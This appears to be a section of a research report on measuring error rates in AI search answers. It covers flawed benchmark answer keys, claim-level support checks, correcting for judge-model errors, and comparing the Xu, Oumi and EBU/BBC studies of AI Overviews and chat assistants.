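An error rate of 3% in the answer key hardly matters for a model that gets 60% of the questions wrong, but it matters much more for a good search product. In Oumi's test, about 9% of the overviews written by Gemini 3 were marked incorrect. If 3% of the reference answers were faulty and each caused a correct overview to be marked incorrect, about a third of those apparent errors would come from the benchmark.

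A team at Google made a cleaner version with 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). The original had 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, so the team removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics. They also removed questions whose source pages came from publishers that restrict how AI companies use their content. They then checked the remaining 1,218 questions against several sources and dropped 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. This is four times OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. By that stage the team had favored questions that leading models got wrong, and models are especially likely to be marked wrong on a question with a faulty answer key.

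Haas and colleagues also found that numbers were graded too strictly. The answer key gave the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour as 105 kilometers, and the judge marked an answer of 103 as incorrect. The new key accepts anything from 103 to 107. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

Webb answers Google's objection by noting that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. This doesn't show that the faulty keys are harmless, because the scores are similar partly due to two changes that offset each other. Removing bad questions made the test easier, and Haas and colleagues then made it harder by removing questions that all the leading models could answer. A better check would be to rerun the searches and grade the answers with the corrected key.

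Haas and colleagues warn that their version is suitable only for testing what models remember, since models with search tools answer almost every question correctly. Other benchmarks also have faulty answer keys, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports errors in fifteen of them. In one arithmetic problem, Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and buys 3 more there. The key wrongly gives 9 as the number he brought.

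### What expert readers catch

An expert can judge a whole answer, including parts that no answer key anticipates. In June and July 2025, professional journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, and some added questions about their own countries. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized the project with the BBC and described it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

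The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts problems in assistants' answers into 38 types, and its examples include errors that other methods would miss. Copilot stated that NATO had 30 members and accurately cited a 2023 news story, but Sweden had joined since then and there were 32. Checking the answer against the cited page would not have revealed the error. Perplexity stated that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years. A Lithuanian evaluator pointed out that he had spent four of those years as prime minister, and suspected that the error came from a source's remark about his 25 years in power.

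Experts also notice faulty reasoning. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian news site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the site, he had not. It treated missing information as a denial, much as Google's overview did with Yo-Yo Ma.

This kind of reading is slow, and experts do not always agree. In the physician-graded data that Agnoli and colleagues re-analyzed for their health audit, agreement among physicians was 0.681 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Evaluators may also have an interest in the result. Broadcasters, for example, compete with AI assistants for the same audience. Written criteria reduce the room for personal judgment and let a model do the grading, but they can catch only the problems their writers foresaw.

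### Checking an answer claim by claim

Claim checking, like the citation recall score described earlier, compares each statement in an answer with the pages the answer cites. It needs no answer key, so researchers can apply it to any question. Xu and colleagues used it on thousands of AI Overviews. One of their examples is a short overview about the 2026 National Football League (NFL) Draft, where teams choose new players. The overview gives the dates, the city, two venues, the starting time of each day's rounds, and the television channels and streaming services that will show the draft.

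The first step is to capture the answer as a user would see it. Xu and colleagues opened Google in a fresh browser with no history, so earlier searches could not affect the result. Their software typed each search one character at a time to avoid looking like a robot, then clicked "Show more" to reveal the full overview. Oumi instead took screenshots and used software to extract the text.

Next, a language model splits the answer into claims that make sense by themselves. For example, "The three-day event" becomes "The 2026 NFL Draft is a three-day event." The model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, divided the draft overview into 13 claims. The list has some flaws. The first claim contains both the dates and the city, so an error in either would make the whole claim fail. Two claims both place the first round on Thursday. The list also omits that ESPN will broadcast the draft, although the overview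 names ESPN first among the channels, so the check would have missed an error there.

Such omissions were common. Two people reviewed the 1,379 claims the model extracted from 100 overviews. They found only 24 faulty claims but 273 missing facts, so the model had captured about 83% of the facts.

The third step is to fetch the cited pages, which can add errors to the count that the product did not make. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, so a claim taken from a YouTube video could look unsupported. They calculated that the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3% if the uncollected pages supported every such claim in the overviews that linked to them. Pages can also change. Overviews about the weather gave live figures, but the forecast pages had often been updated by the time the software fetched them. This was the main reason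 that only 48% of claims in the climate category passed the check.

Other teams dealt with unreadable pages differently. Agnoli and colleagues set a statement aside if the pages they could read did not support it but another cited page was unavailable. Oumi analyzed only overviews whose links all led to a specific passage it could find. This method is cleaner, but it kept only 1,609 of more than 4,000 questions, and overviews with such links may not be typical.

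The judge model then labels each claim. Xu and colleagues used five labels. The table shows how they apply to the claim that the first round starts on Thursday, April 23, at 8 p.m. Eastern time, using invented page contents.

| Label | What the cited pages might contain | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Round 1: Thursday, April 23, 8 p.m. ET" | Supported |
| Vague | "The draft opens on Thursday evening, April 23" | Supported |
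| Ambiguous | One page gives 8 p.m. and another gives 7 p.m. | Unsupported |
| Incorrect | The page that covers the schedule gives 7 p.m. | Unsupported |
| Omitted | No page gives a day or time for the first round | Unsupported |

The boundary between vague and omitted is partly subjective. One claim gave 10:30 p.m. as the approximate end of the 2026 Oscars. The page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony, and another page gave only the usual length of the show. The grader labeled the claim vague, so it counted as supported, but a stricter grader might have rejected it.

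The result also depends on which cited pages a study checks and how much text it treats as one statement. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages cited for that particular statement. The second rule is stricter but closer to what a reader expects from a link. Agnoli's team also treated a whole paragraph or bullet point as one statement and passed it if at least half of its factual sentences had support, so a paragraph with two factual sentences would pass even if one were unsupported.

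The last step is to compare the model judge's labels with people's. In the study by Xu and colleagues, two people relabeled 100 of the claims, 20 from each category, and their agreed labels matched the model's on 98. In both mismatches the model had overstated the support, once for a claim it labeled clear and once for one it labeled vague. If both claims were unsupported and the sample was typical, about 5% of the claims labeled supported should have been labeled unsupported, and the unsupported share would be about 15% instead of 11%. If the claim labeled clear was only vague, the correction would be much smaller. A sample of 20 per label is too small to settle this.

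### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model can reject a supported statement or pass an unsupported one. These mistakes do not simply cancel out, but researchers can correct for them if people have checked a sample of the judge's decisions.

Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a classifier that Oumi built to compare statements with source documents. People also judged 100 of the statements.

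| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| People: unsupported | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of supported statements that the judge passes, here 51/67 = 76.1%. Specificity is the share of unsupported statements that it rejects, here 30/33 = 90.9%. The statements that a judge passes are a mixture of good statements rightly passed and bad ones wrongly passed, so

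observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

HallOumi passed 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check in the full audit. The corrected rate is therefore

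(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 = 56.7%

If 567 of 1,000 statements are supported, HallOumi passes about 432 of them and wrongly passes about 39 of the other 433. In total, it passes about 471 statements, or 47.1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a score not corrected for the judge's errors is usually too high for a bad system and too low for a good one. With HallOumi's error rates, the score is too high when less than about 28% of statements are supported, and too low when more are. The judge's errors also make products look more alike. If two products truly differed by 10 percentage points, HallOumi would measure a gap of about 6.7 points.

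The 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from 45.3% to 68.6%, even though the audit covered thousands of statements. About 98% of this uncertainty comes from the 100 statements that people checked, according to Lee and colleagues' variance formula. The specificity estimate is based on only 33 statements, and if HallOumi had wrongly passed five of them instead of three, the corrected rate would have been 52.4%. Checking 400 statements by hand instead of 100 would roughly halve the width of the interval, while collecting four times as many overviews would barely change it.

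The interval also leaves out some sources of uncertainty. It treats the human labels as correct, but two people labeled separate sets of 60 and 40 statements, so neither checked the other's work. The formula assumes that the judge is equally reliable across the whole collection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same correction to a comparison of scientific peer reviews, acknowledges this limitation.

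A judge's error rates may not carry over between tasks. Webb reports that a hand check of 25 accurate overviews found no false positives and about 3% false negatives for Oumi's detector. In the health audit, HallOumi rejected 24% of the statements that people considered supported. Oumi used a newer version of the model and shorter, simpler answers, so both figures could be right. But a small check of accurate overviews is weak evidence of how well a judge handles inaccurate ones.

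*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is for a very poor judge. If sensitivity and specificity were both 55%, the denominator would be 0.10 (0.55 + 0.55 − 1), and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate would become an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

### Asking the same question again

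Repeating a question can reveal guesswork without an answer key. Wei and colleagues asked models each question 100 times and found that the more often a model gave an answer, the more likely it was to be right. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being correct. This method can't catch an error that has a stable cause, such as a search product always retrieving the old weedkiller label and therefore answering "24 hours" every time.

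Variation also makes errors harder to count. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same shopping questions to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini every day for nine days. He compared the websites each product cited from one run to the next, using the Jaccard similarity described earlier, on which identical lists score 1. The median similarity was 0.50 for Perplexity, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT and about 0.30 for Gemini.

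Changes to the web explain little of this variation. When Sielinski repeated questions about running gear every ten minutes for about four hours, the share of Gemini's citations that went to *Runner's World* still ranged from 5.3% to 7.7%. He measured sources, not correctness, and two different pages can lead to the same right answer. But when the sources change this much, one run cannot establish that a product reliably answers a question correctly, and failing to reproduce someone's screenshot doesn't prove that the screenshot was fake.

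Averaging over many questions reduces the problem, but small tests remain unreliable. If a product's true error rate were 10%, the rate measured on 100 randomly chosen questions could easily fall anywhere from 4% to 16%. A difference of a few points between two products, or between this year's test and last year's, may therefore be due to chance.

A related method compares two answers on the same results page, as Hu's team did with AI Overviews and featured snippets in its study of pregnancy and baby care. Both answers appear to the same reader at the same time, so the web can't have changed between them. If the answers contradict each other, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because both features draw on Google's index and may repeat an error from the same page.

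### How good automatic detectors are

A detector is most useful if it can stop an error before anyone reads it. Answers have to appear within seconds, so software has to do the checking. The kinds of model that grade answers in studies can do this, but how closely they agree with human judgments depends heavily on the task.

| Judge model | Task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT grader (Wei and colleagues) | Match a short answer to a reference | 298 of 300 |
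| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning (Xu and colleagues) | Give a claim one of five labels | 98 of 100 |
| GPT-5.4 (*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*) | Decide whether two items from peer reviews are similar | 152 of 164 |
| HallOumi (Agnoli and colleagues) | Decide whether cited pages support a health statement | 81 of 100 |

The samples differ too much to rank the models from these results, but they do suggest that matching a short answer to a key is much easier than reading several long medical pages.

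When a detector is used as a filter, the kinds of mistakes it makes matter more than its overall agreement rate. In the hand-checked sample, HallOumi caught 30 of the 33 unsupported statements but also flagged 16 of the 67 supported ones. Suppose a product used it to delete flagged statements, and 11% of the product's statements were unsupported, the rate Xu and colleagues found. Out of 1,000 statements, it would delete about 100 of the 110 unsupported ones and about 213 supported ones, so about two-thirds of the deletions would be mistakes. This share grows as the product becomes more reliable, so a detector that works well on a poor system may do more harm than good on a better one.

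Repairing a flagged answer would preserve more of it than deleting it, but the detector has to find the error first. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the detector missed 203 answers that people had marked as containing hallucinations, so the system never tried to repair them. Automatic judges assessed what remained in the repaired answers and often disagreed with one another. The experiment used only one benchmark, so other systems may do better.

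The benchmarks for detectors have faulty labels too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used judge models to pick out suspicious examples in fact-checking datasets, then reviewed them by hand, correcting the wrong labels and moving the ambiguous examples into a separate collection. Without such a review, a detector's correct answer can be marked wrong, and a small difference between two detectors' scores may mean very little.

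### What companies check, and what Google's figure counts

In its May 2024 response to the viral mistakes in AI Overviews, Google said it had people try to provoke failures before launch (red-teaming). It also evaluated answers to samples of typical searches and tried the feature on part of its real search traffic. Red-teaming is meant to find the worst cases, while typical searches give a better idea of the average. Google conceded that nothing quite matched "having millions of people using the feature."

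After release, Google monitors feedback and outside reports, and responds by changing its algorithms or removing answers that break its content policies. Reports from users and journalists help reveal failures that testers did not imagine, such as the reply to a search for "disregard", but they often miss a plausible wrong date because most readers who ask for a date do not already know it.

This monitoring is the background to the figure mentioned earlier, a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. The figure excludes ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, so it is not an error rate. If 5% of overviews contained an ordinary factual mistake, 7 million such queries would produce 350,000 wrong answers, and Google could still truthfully report fewer than one violation.

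The figure also includes only violations that someone reported or a system detected, and Google did not estimate how many it had missed. Because the figure counts unique queries, a bad answer counts once whether one person or a million people saw it. The accuracy rate from Google's own tests, which Google left out of its 2024 post, would be far more informative.

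## What tests of deployed features have found, and why their error rates differ

Google has not published an accuracy rate for AI Overviews, so the best figures come from outsiders. Three large tests produced different error rates, which could all be right because the testers asked different questions and counted different things. Xu's team found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews. Oumi found that 9% of overviews gave a wrong answer and that about half gave a right answer with at least one unsupported claim. Journalists working with the EBU and the BBC found a significant problem in 45% of the news answers they read from four chat assistants.

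### Claims in AI Overviews

From March 13 to April 21, 2026, Xu and colleagues collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States, ran each one and saved any overview that appeared, along with the pages it cited. This gave them 7,583 overviews. They excluded 80 that contained no checkable claims and 12 that cited only social media. The remaining 7,491 contained 98,020 claims, about 13 each.

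| What the cited pages contained | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| A broader or less precise version of it | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Nothing about it | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| A contradiction of it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Conflicting statements about it | 1,367 | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to the 11.0% of claims that were unsupported, apart from rounding. Most of these claims added to the sources rather than contradicting them. One overview stated that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentioned. That could well be true, and the model could have learned it in training. A contradiction is a stronger sign of a mistake. For example, another overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, while a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

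The study measured whether sources supported the claims, not whether the claims were true. Its figure of 11.0% may be too high because the team did not collect social media and video pages. The lower figure of 5.3% assumes that those pages supported all 5,658 claims rated missing or contradicted in the overviews that linked to them.

This assumption is too generous for claims that a readable page contradicts. Even if a Facebook post agrees with such a claim, the sources conflict, and the team counts a claim with conflicting sources as unsupported. If the uncollected pages could change the result only for claims that no readable page mentioned, the rate would fall to about 6.7%.

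The 5.3% figure does not correct for weather pages that changed before the software fetched them. Pages about school closures caused a similar problem. Removing 12 overviews about closures and similar local searches raised the supported share in the jobs and education category from 76.9% to 87.7%. But these topics had little effect on the overall rate. There were 128 overviews about climate, and if they contained the usual number of claims, leaving them out would lower the overall unsupported rate from 11.0% to about 10.3%. The judge model's leniency, on the other hand, could have made the unsupported rate too low by as much as four points.

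Once the team removed the searches with live answers, the supported share for topics other than climate ranged from 85.9% for shopping to 94.8% for health. The health figure comes from only 74 overviews.

The sample is also limited because the team ran every search from Virginia and about half of the searches were about sport. Many searches trended on more than one day, but giving each distinct search equal weight only changed the supported share from 88.97% to 89.11%. When the same search produced an overview on two dates, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases.

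### Unsupported claims come in clusters

A rate of 11% might suggest that nearly every overview contains an unsupported claim or two. Suppose that each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported. The chance that all 13 claims in an average overview were supported would be

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22

So about 22% of overviews would be fully supported. In fact, 3,141 of the 7,491 were, or 41.9%.

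Differences in length explain part of the gap, because a short overview has fewer chances to fail. Imagine that half of all overviews had 5 claims and the other half had 21, which still averages 13. With independent errors, the fully supported share would be

(0.89⁵ + 0.89²¹) / 2 ≈ (0.56 + 0.09) / 2 ≈ 0.32

The worst overviews are better evidence that errors cluster. In 205 of the 7,491 overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims, and in 64 they supported none. If every overview had 13 claims and errors were independent, only one or two overviews would fall below half. Some of the 205 were probably very short and others about the weather, but these are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

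The 4,350 overviews with any unsupported claims had an average of 2.5 each. This clustering would be expected if many errors begin before the writing stage. If the search retrieves pages about last year's event, for example, or the model relies on its memory for a whole answer, several sentences can have errors. A reader who finds one claim missing from the cited pages therefore has good reason to check the rest of that overview.

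### Oumi's test for the New York Times

According to The Star, Oumi tested whether overviews answered questions correctly by running 4,326 searches from the SimpleQA benchmark. It ran them in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, which means roughly 260 more correct answers. With this many questions, the improvement is much too large to be due to chance.

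The remaining 9% is not the error rate for everyday searches, because SimpleQA is deliberately difficult and Oumi judged only the requested fact.

The Star also reports that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own test. It describes Google's results as similar to Oumi's, but 28% is about three times Oumi's 9%. Google says the rates differ because overviews draw on search results, while its test measured the model working alone. This is plausible, and if the questions were comparable, search prevented about two-thirds of the errors.

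Oumi could check support for only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews. Webb, who wrote the company's account of the study, divides them into three groups.

| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

Webb calls only the first group "trustworthy", which makes 61% of the overviews untrustworthy, although the title of his article gives the figure as 50%. The result is better when counting claims instead of overviews, with 67% of the 4,876 claims supported.

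Even so, a third of the claims were unsupported, three times the rate in the study by Xu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Oumi's checker read less of each page. Google's links often lead to a particular passage, and Oumi gave its checker that passage with the page's title and address. If the passage gives the year of an award and the next paragraph gives the city, a claim about the city would count as unsupported in Oumi's test but supported in the study by Xu's team, which used the text of the whole page.

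Oumi's rule has some merit, because a reader who follows the link arrives at that passage and may not read the rest of the page. But it cannot show that the page lacks the claim or that the model invented it. Webb acknowledges that Google's system may use other parts of the cited pages, or pages it does not list, so he overstates the finding when he describes a third of the claims as "hallucinated".

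The linked passages supported about half of the claims in incorrect overviews and about two-thirds of those in correct ones. Support was therefore at least a weak sign of accuracy on these short factual questions, whereas in the health audit the two were almost unrelated.

### How a percentage changed its meaning

Oumi also compared support before and after the upgrade to Gemini 3, but could do so only for the 158 questions where both runs produced an overview with usable links.

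| Share of all 158 answers | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

These percentages are shares of all answers, including the wrong ones. The New York Times article that The Star reprinted treats them as shares of the correct answers. It states that correct answers were "ungrounded" 37% of the time in October and 56% in February. To get those shares, one has to leave out the incorrect answers:

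Gemini 2: 37 / (37 + 52) ≈ 42%

Gemini 3: 56 / (56 + 38) ≈ 60%

The article therefore understated both figures, although the increase is almost the same either way, at 18 or 19 percentage points. It correctly stated that more than half of the accurate responses were ungrounded. In the larger set of 1,609 overviews, 842 of the 1,472 accurate responses, or 57%, were ungrounded.

A sample of 158 questions is large enough to show that the increase was not just luck, but too small to measure it precisely. If one treats the two runs as separate samples, the true increase could be from about 8 to 30 points. The 158 questions are also less than 4% of the original set and may not be typical of the rest.

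The increase also does not prove that Gemini 3 invented more. If it wrote longer overviews, each one had more chances to include an unsupported claim. If Google began linking to shorter passages, those passages would have supported fewer of the claims. Either change would make an answer harder to check through its links, even if the model relied on the retrieved pages as much as before.

### Google's objections and Oumi's replies

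Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA has faulty answers and unrealistic questions. Google prefers its own version, SimpleQA Verified. Webb points to Gemini's similar scores on the two versions and asks readers to decide whether a test of Google's product should have to use Google's questions.

Both of Google's objections to the 9% error rate are reasonable. They apply less to the finding that a third of claims were unsupported, because checking a claim against a linked passage doesn't require an answer key. The share of unsupported claims would still change with other questions, but Google has not shown that it would fall.

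Other critics asked how one AI system could judge another when both make mistakes. Webb answers that people checked a sample of the judgments by hand, that statistical methods can account for the errors they found, and that Google also uses models as judges. This is a fair defense of the method, but it supports this particular test less well because the sample he describes contained only 25 accurate overviews. His account is also inconsistent about which model judged correctness, naming GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. Oumi sells tools for building such checkers, which the article promotes, so Oumi has a commercial interest in the result, as Google does.

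### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The most alarming number from the study is an estimate that Google gives "tens of millions" of wrong answers every hour. The Star attributes this to Oumi's analysis and bases it on more than 5 trillion Google searches a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so

5,000,000,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 0.09 ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

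This arithmetic works only if every search produces an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of their searches. With that trigger rate, the estimate becomes

571 million × 0.137 × 0.09 ≈ 7 million wrong answers an hour

That is still about 117,000 a minute, but roughly a seventh of the original estimate. Even 10 million an hour, at the same error rate, would require Google to show an overview on almost 20% of searches.

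The estimate of seven million is also unreliable. The 13.7% trigger rate comes from trending US searches, while the 5 trillion covers all kinds of searches worldwide. When Xu and colleagues gave each distinct search equal weight, the trigger rate rose to 16.0%, which would raise the estimate to about 8 million. The error rate is even less certain, because it comes from deliberately difficult questions. If ordinary overviews were wrong 3% of the time, the estimate would be a little over 2 million. The total is probably in the millions, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

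### News answers judged by journalists

The EBU and the BBC published their study in October 2025. The participating broadcasters had asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions between May 24 and June 10. Journalists rated several qualities of each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, without knowing which assistant had written it. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

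The main results cover 2,709 answers to the 30 core questions. Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The table breaks the results down by assistant. Its factual accuracy column excludes misquotations, which the 20% accuracy figure includes.

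| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the lowest rate of serious factual errors. Its overall rate of 76% came mostly from sourcing problems. About 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. In 54% of its answers, it credited information to a broadcaster but linked to another publisher or gave no link. For example, it attributed an explanation of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links led to CBC's site.

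The wording of the questions may have caused many of these false credits. Each question began with an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed it only by naming the broadcaster. People who ask without this instruction might see fewer false credits. But the other assistants received the same instruction, and none made this mistake in more than 4% of answers.

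A quick search should have prevented some of the factual errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

Other answers were misleading because they left out context. ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024, which suggests that it had little effect on most of them. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those.

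The choice of questions strongly affected the results. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A test of only questions like the second would have found a much lower rate for the same products.

The share of answers with a significant issue also varied by broadcaster, from 26% to 67%, even though all of them used the same core questions. Part of this variation could reflect real differences between languages or in the available news coverage. The EBU gave the journalists detailed instructions and examples, but acknowledges that they probably still applied the rating scale differently. Since each broadcaster judged only about 120 core answers, the study cannot show which languages the assistants handle worst.

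It also does not measure the error rate of Google's search features, and the 76% applies only to the Gemini assistant. The team left out AI Overviews because Google often showed none for current news questions, including most of the core questions. It left out AI Mode because that feature was not yet available outside the United States.

### Change since the BBC's first round

The study followed a smaller BBC study, published in February 2025, of answers from December 2024. In the first round, 51% of answers had significant issues and 91% had at least some issues, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. Comparing the 51% with the later 45% would be misleading because the second round added 21 other broadcasters. The EBU report instead compares the BBC's own results from the two rounds.

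| Significant issues in BBC tests | First round (362 answers) | Second round (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Separating opinion from fact | 12% | 3% |

The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance alone, but the six-point fall in accuracy problems could be, because it is within the margin of error for samples of this size. Gemini improved most, with its rate of significant accuracy problems falling from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy.

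Two changes in method make the comparison harder to interpret. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones. If the paid versions were better, the comparison understates the improvement. But the organizers of the second round had to choose their questions further in advance, so fewer questions were about developing stories. Assistants do badly on such stories, so this change would exaggerate the improvement.

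The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No results from a 2026 round have been found. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or the choice of sources. Forum AI used different questions, products and criteria from the EBU study, so these figures do not show that assistants have become worse since then. The gap between 36% and 90% shows how much a failure rate can rise when an answer has to meet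 several criteria at once.

### Why the rates differ

The three main studies differ in almost every choice that affects an error rate.

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb (Oumi) | EBU and BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Trending searches, about half on sport | Obscure facts, chosen to be difficult | News, including disputed and changing stories |
| Unit counted | A claim | An answer for accuracy; an answer or a claim for support | An answer |
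| Strictness | A claim passes if any readable cited page supports it | The requested fact must be right; for support, the linked passages must contain the claim | An answer fails if any quality has a significant issue |
| Grader | A language model | Two language models | Journalists |
| Missing pages | Claims may fail because the team did not collect social media and video pages | Overviews with unusable links do not count toward support | Answers with no direct link fail on sourcing |
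| Main result | 11.0% of claims unsupported | 9% of answers wrong; 33% of claims unsupported | 45% of answers with a significant issue |

Whether a test counts individual claims or whole overviews affects its error rate more than any other factor whose effect can be calculated. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims were unsupported, but 58.1% of overviews contained at least one such claim. Both figures describe the same data, so a headline could accurately report either.

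The similarity between the 58.1% and Oumi's finding that 61% of overviews were either wrong or not fully supported is partly a coincidence. The overviews Xu's team collected had about 13 claims each, while Oumi's had about three. But the claims in Oumi's overviews failed far more often, so a similar share of overviews had a problem.

How strictly a test counts errors matters almost as much. The EBU's headline figure would have been 81% if it had counted every issue instead of only the significant ones, and 20% if it had counted only significant problems with facts and quotations. Oumi's figure is lower still, at 9%, but its graders checked only the requested fact, while the EBU's journalists judged the whole answer.

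Two studies of the same product and subject can disagree widely. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 94.8% of the claims in health overviews, while the health audit that September found support for only 56.7% of cited statements. The studies used different questions and different rules about which cited pages count, which probably explains part of the gap. Google may also have changed the system between April and September, but the two results cannot show whether it did.

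## Whether errors shrink as models become more capable

Tests that put the same questions to successive models are a better guide to whether AI answers are improving than audits of live products, which each use their own questions and rules. In these tests, newer models find facts much better than older ones but don't always stick more closely to their sources. Some errors also begin outside the model, and a better model can do little about them.

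### What a better model can fix

A more capable model should misread fewer questions. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, models from 2024 and 2025 often accepted false premises. In July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had shelled. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), every chatbot asked this question rejected the premise, as did Google's AI Overview. But this is only one question, and Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news that found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts".

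A better model can also search better. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that the only existing rebuttal of some conspiracy theories was in Turkish, and a chatbot found and summarized it for him. Most English speakers would have missed it in a list of links.

But even a more capable model cannot retrieve a page that nobody has written. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in five months. Some of the chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. The models are unlikely to have improved in those few days, so the better answers probably came from the new articles. NPR describes a working paper in which Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, similarly found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often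 when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

When good and bad pages both exist, a model that compares them can avoid some errors. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. But more reasoning does not guarantee better judgment. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on a fact-checking scale that runs to 1. Advanced reasoning added an average of 0.06 points, and web search helped more, but unevenly.

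A better model should make fewer mistakes at the writing stage, such as naming the wrong river near Goldsboro. It has less influence over the last stages. If a product matches links to a finished answer, or cuts a warning to fit a table cell, the fault is in the product's design.

### Finding facts and keeping to sources

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers, is one of the broadest comparisons of models on factual tasks. It covers 15 models and four tests. In the search test, models had to use a search tool. In the memory test, they answered 2,104 questions without tools, all about facts that appear in Wikipedia. The grounding test checked whether a document given to the model supported everything in its long answer. The fourth test used images. The table shows the share of accurate responses from some of the models.

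| Model | Search | Memory | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 63.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 76.4% | 69.0% |
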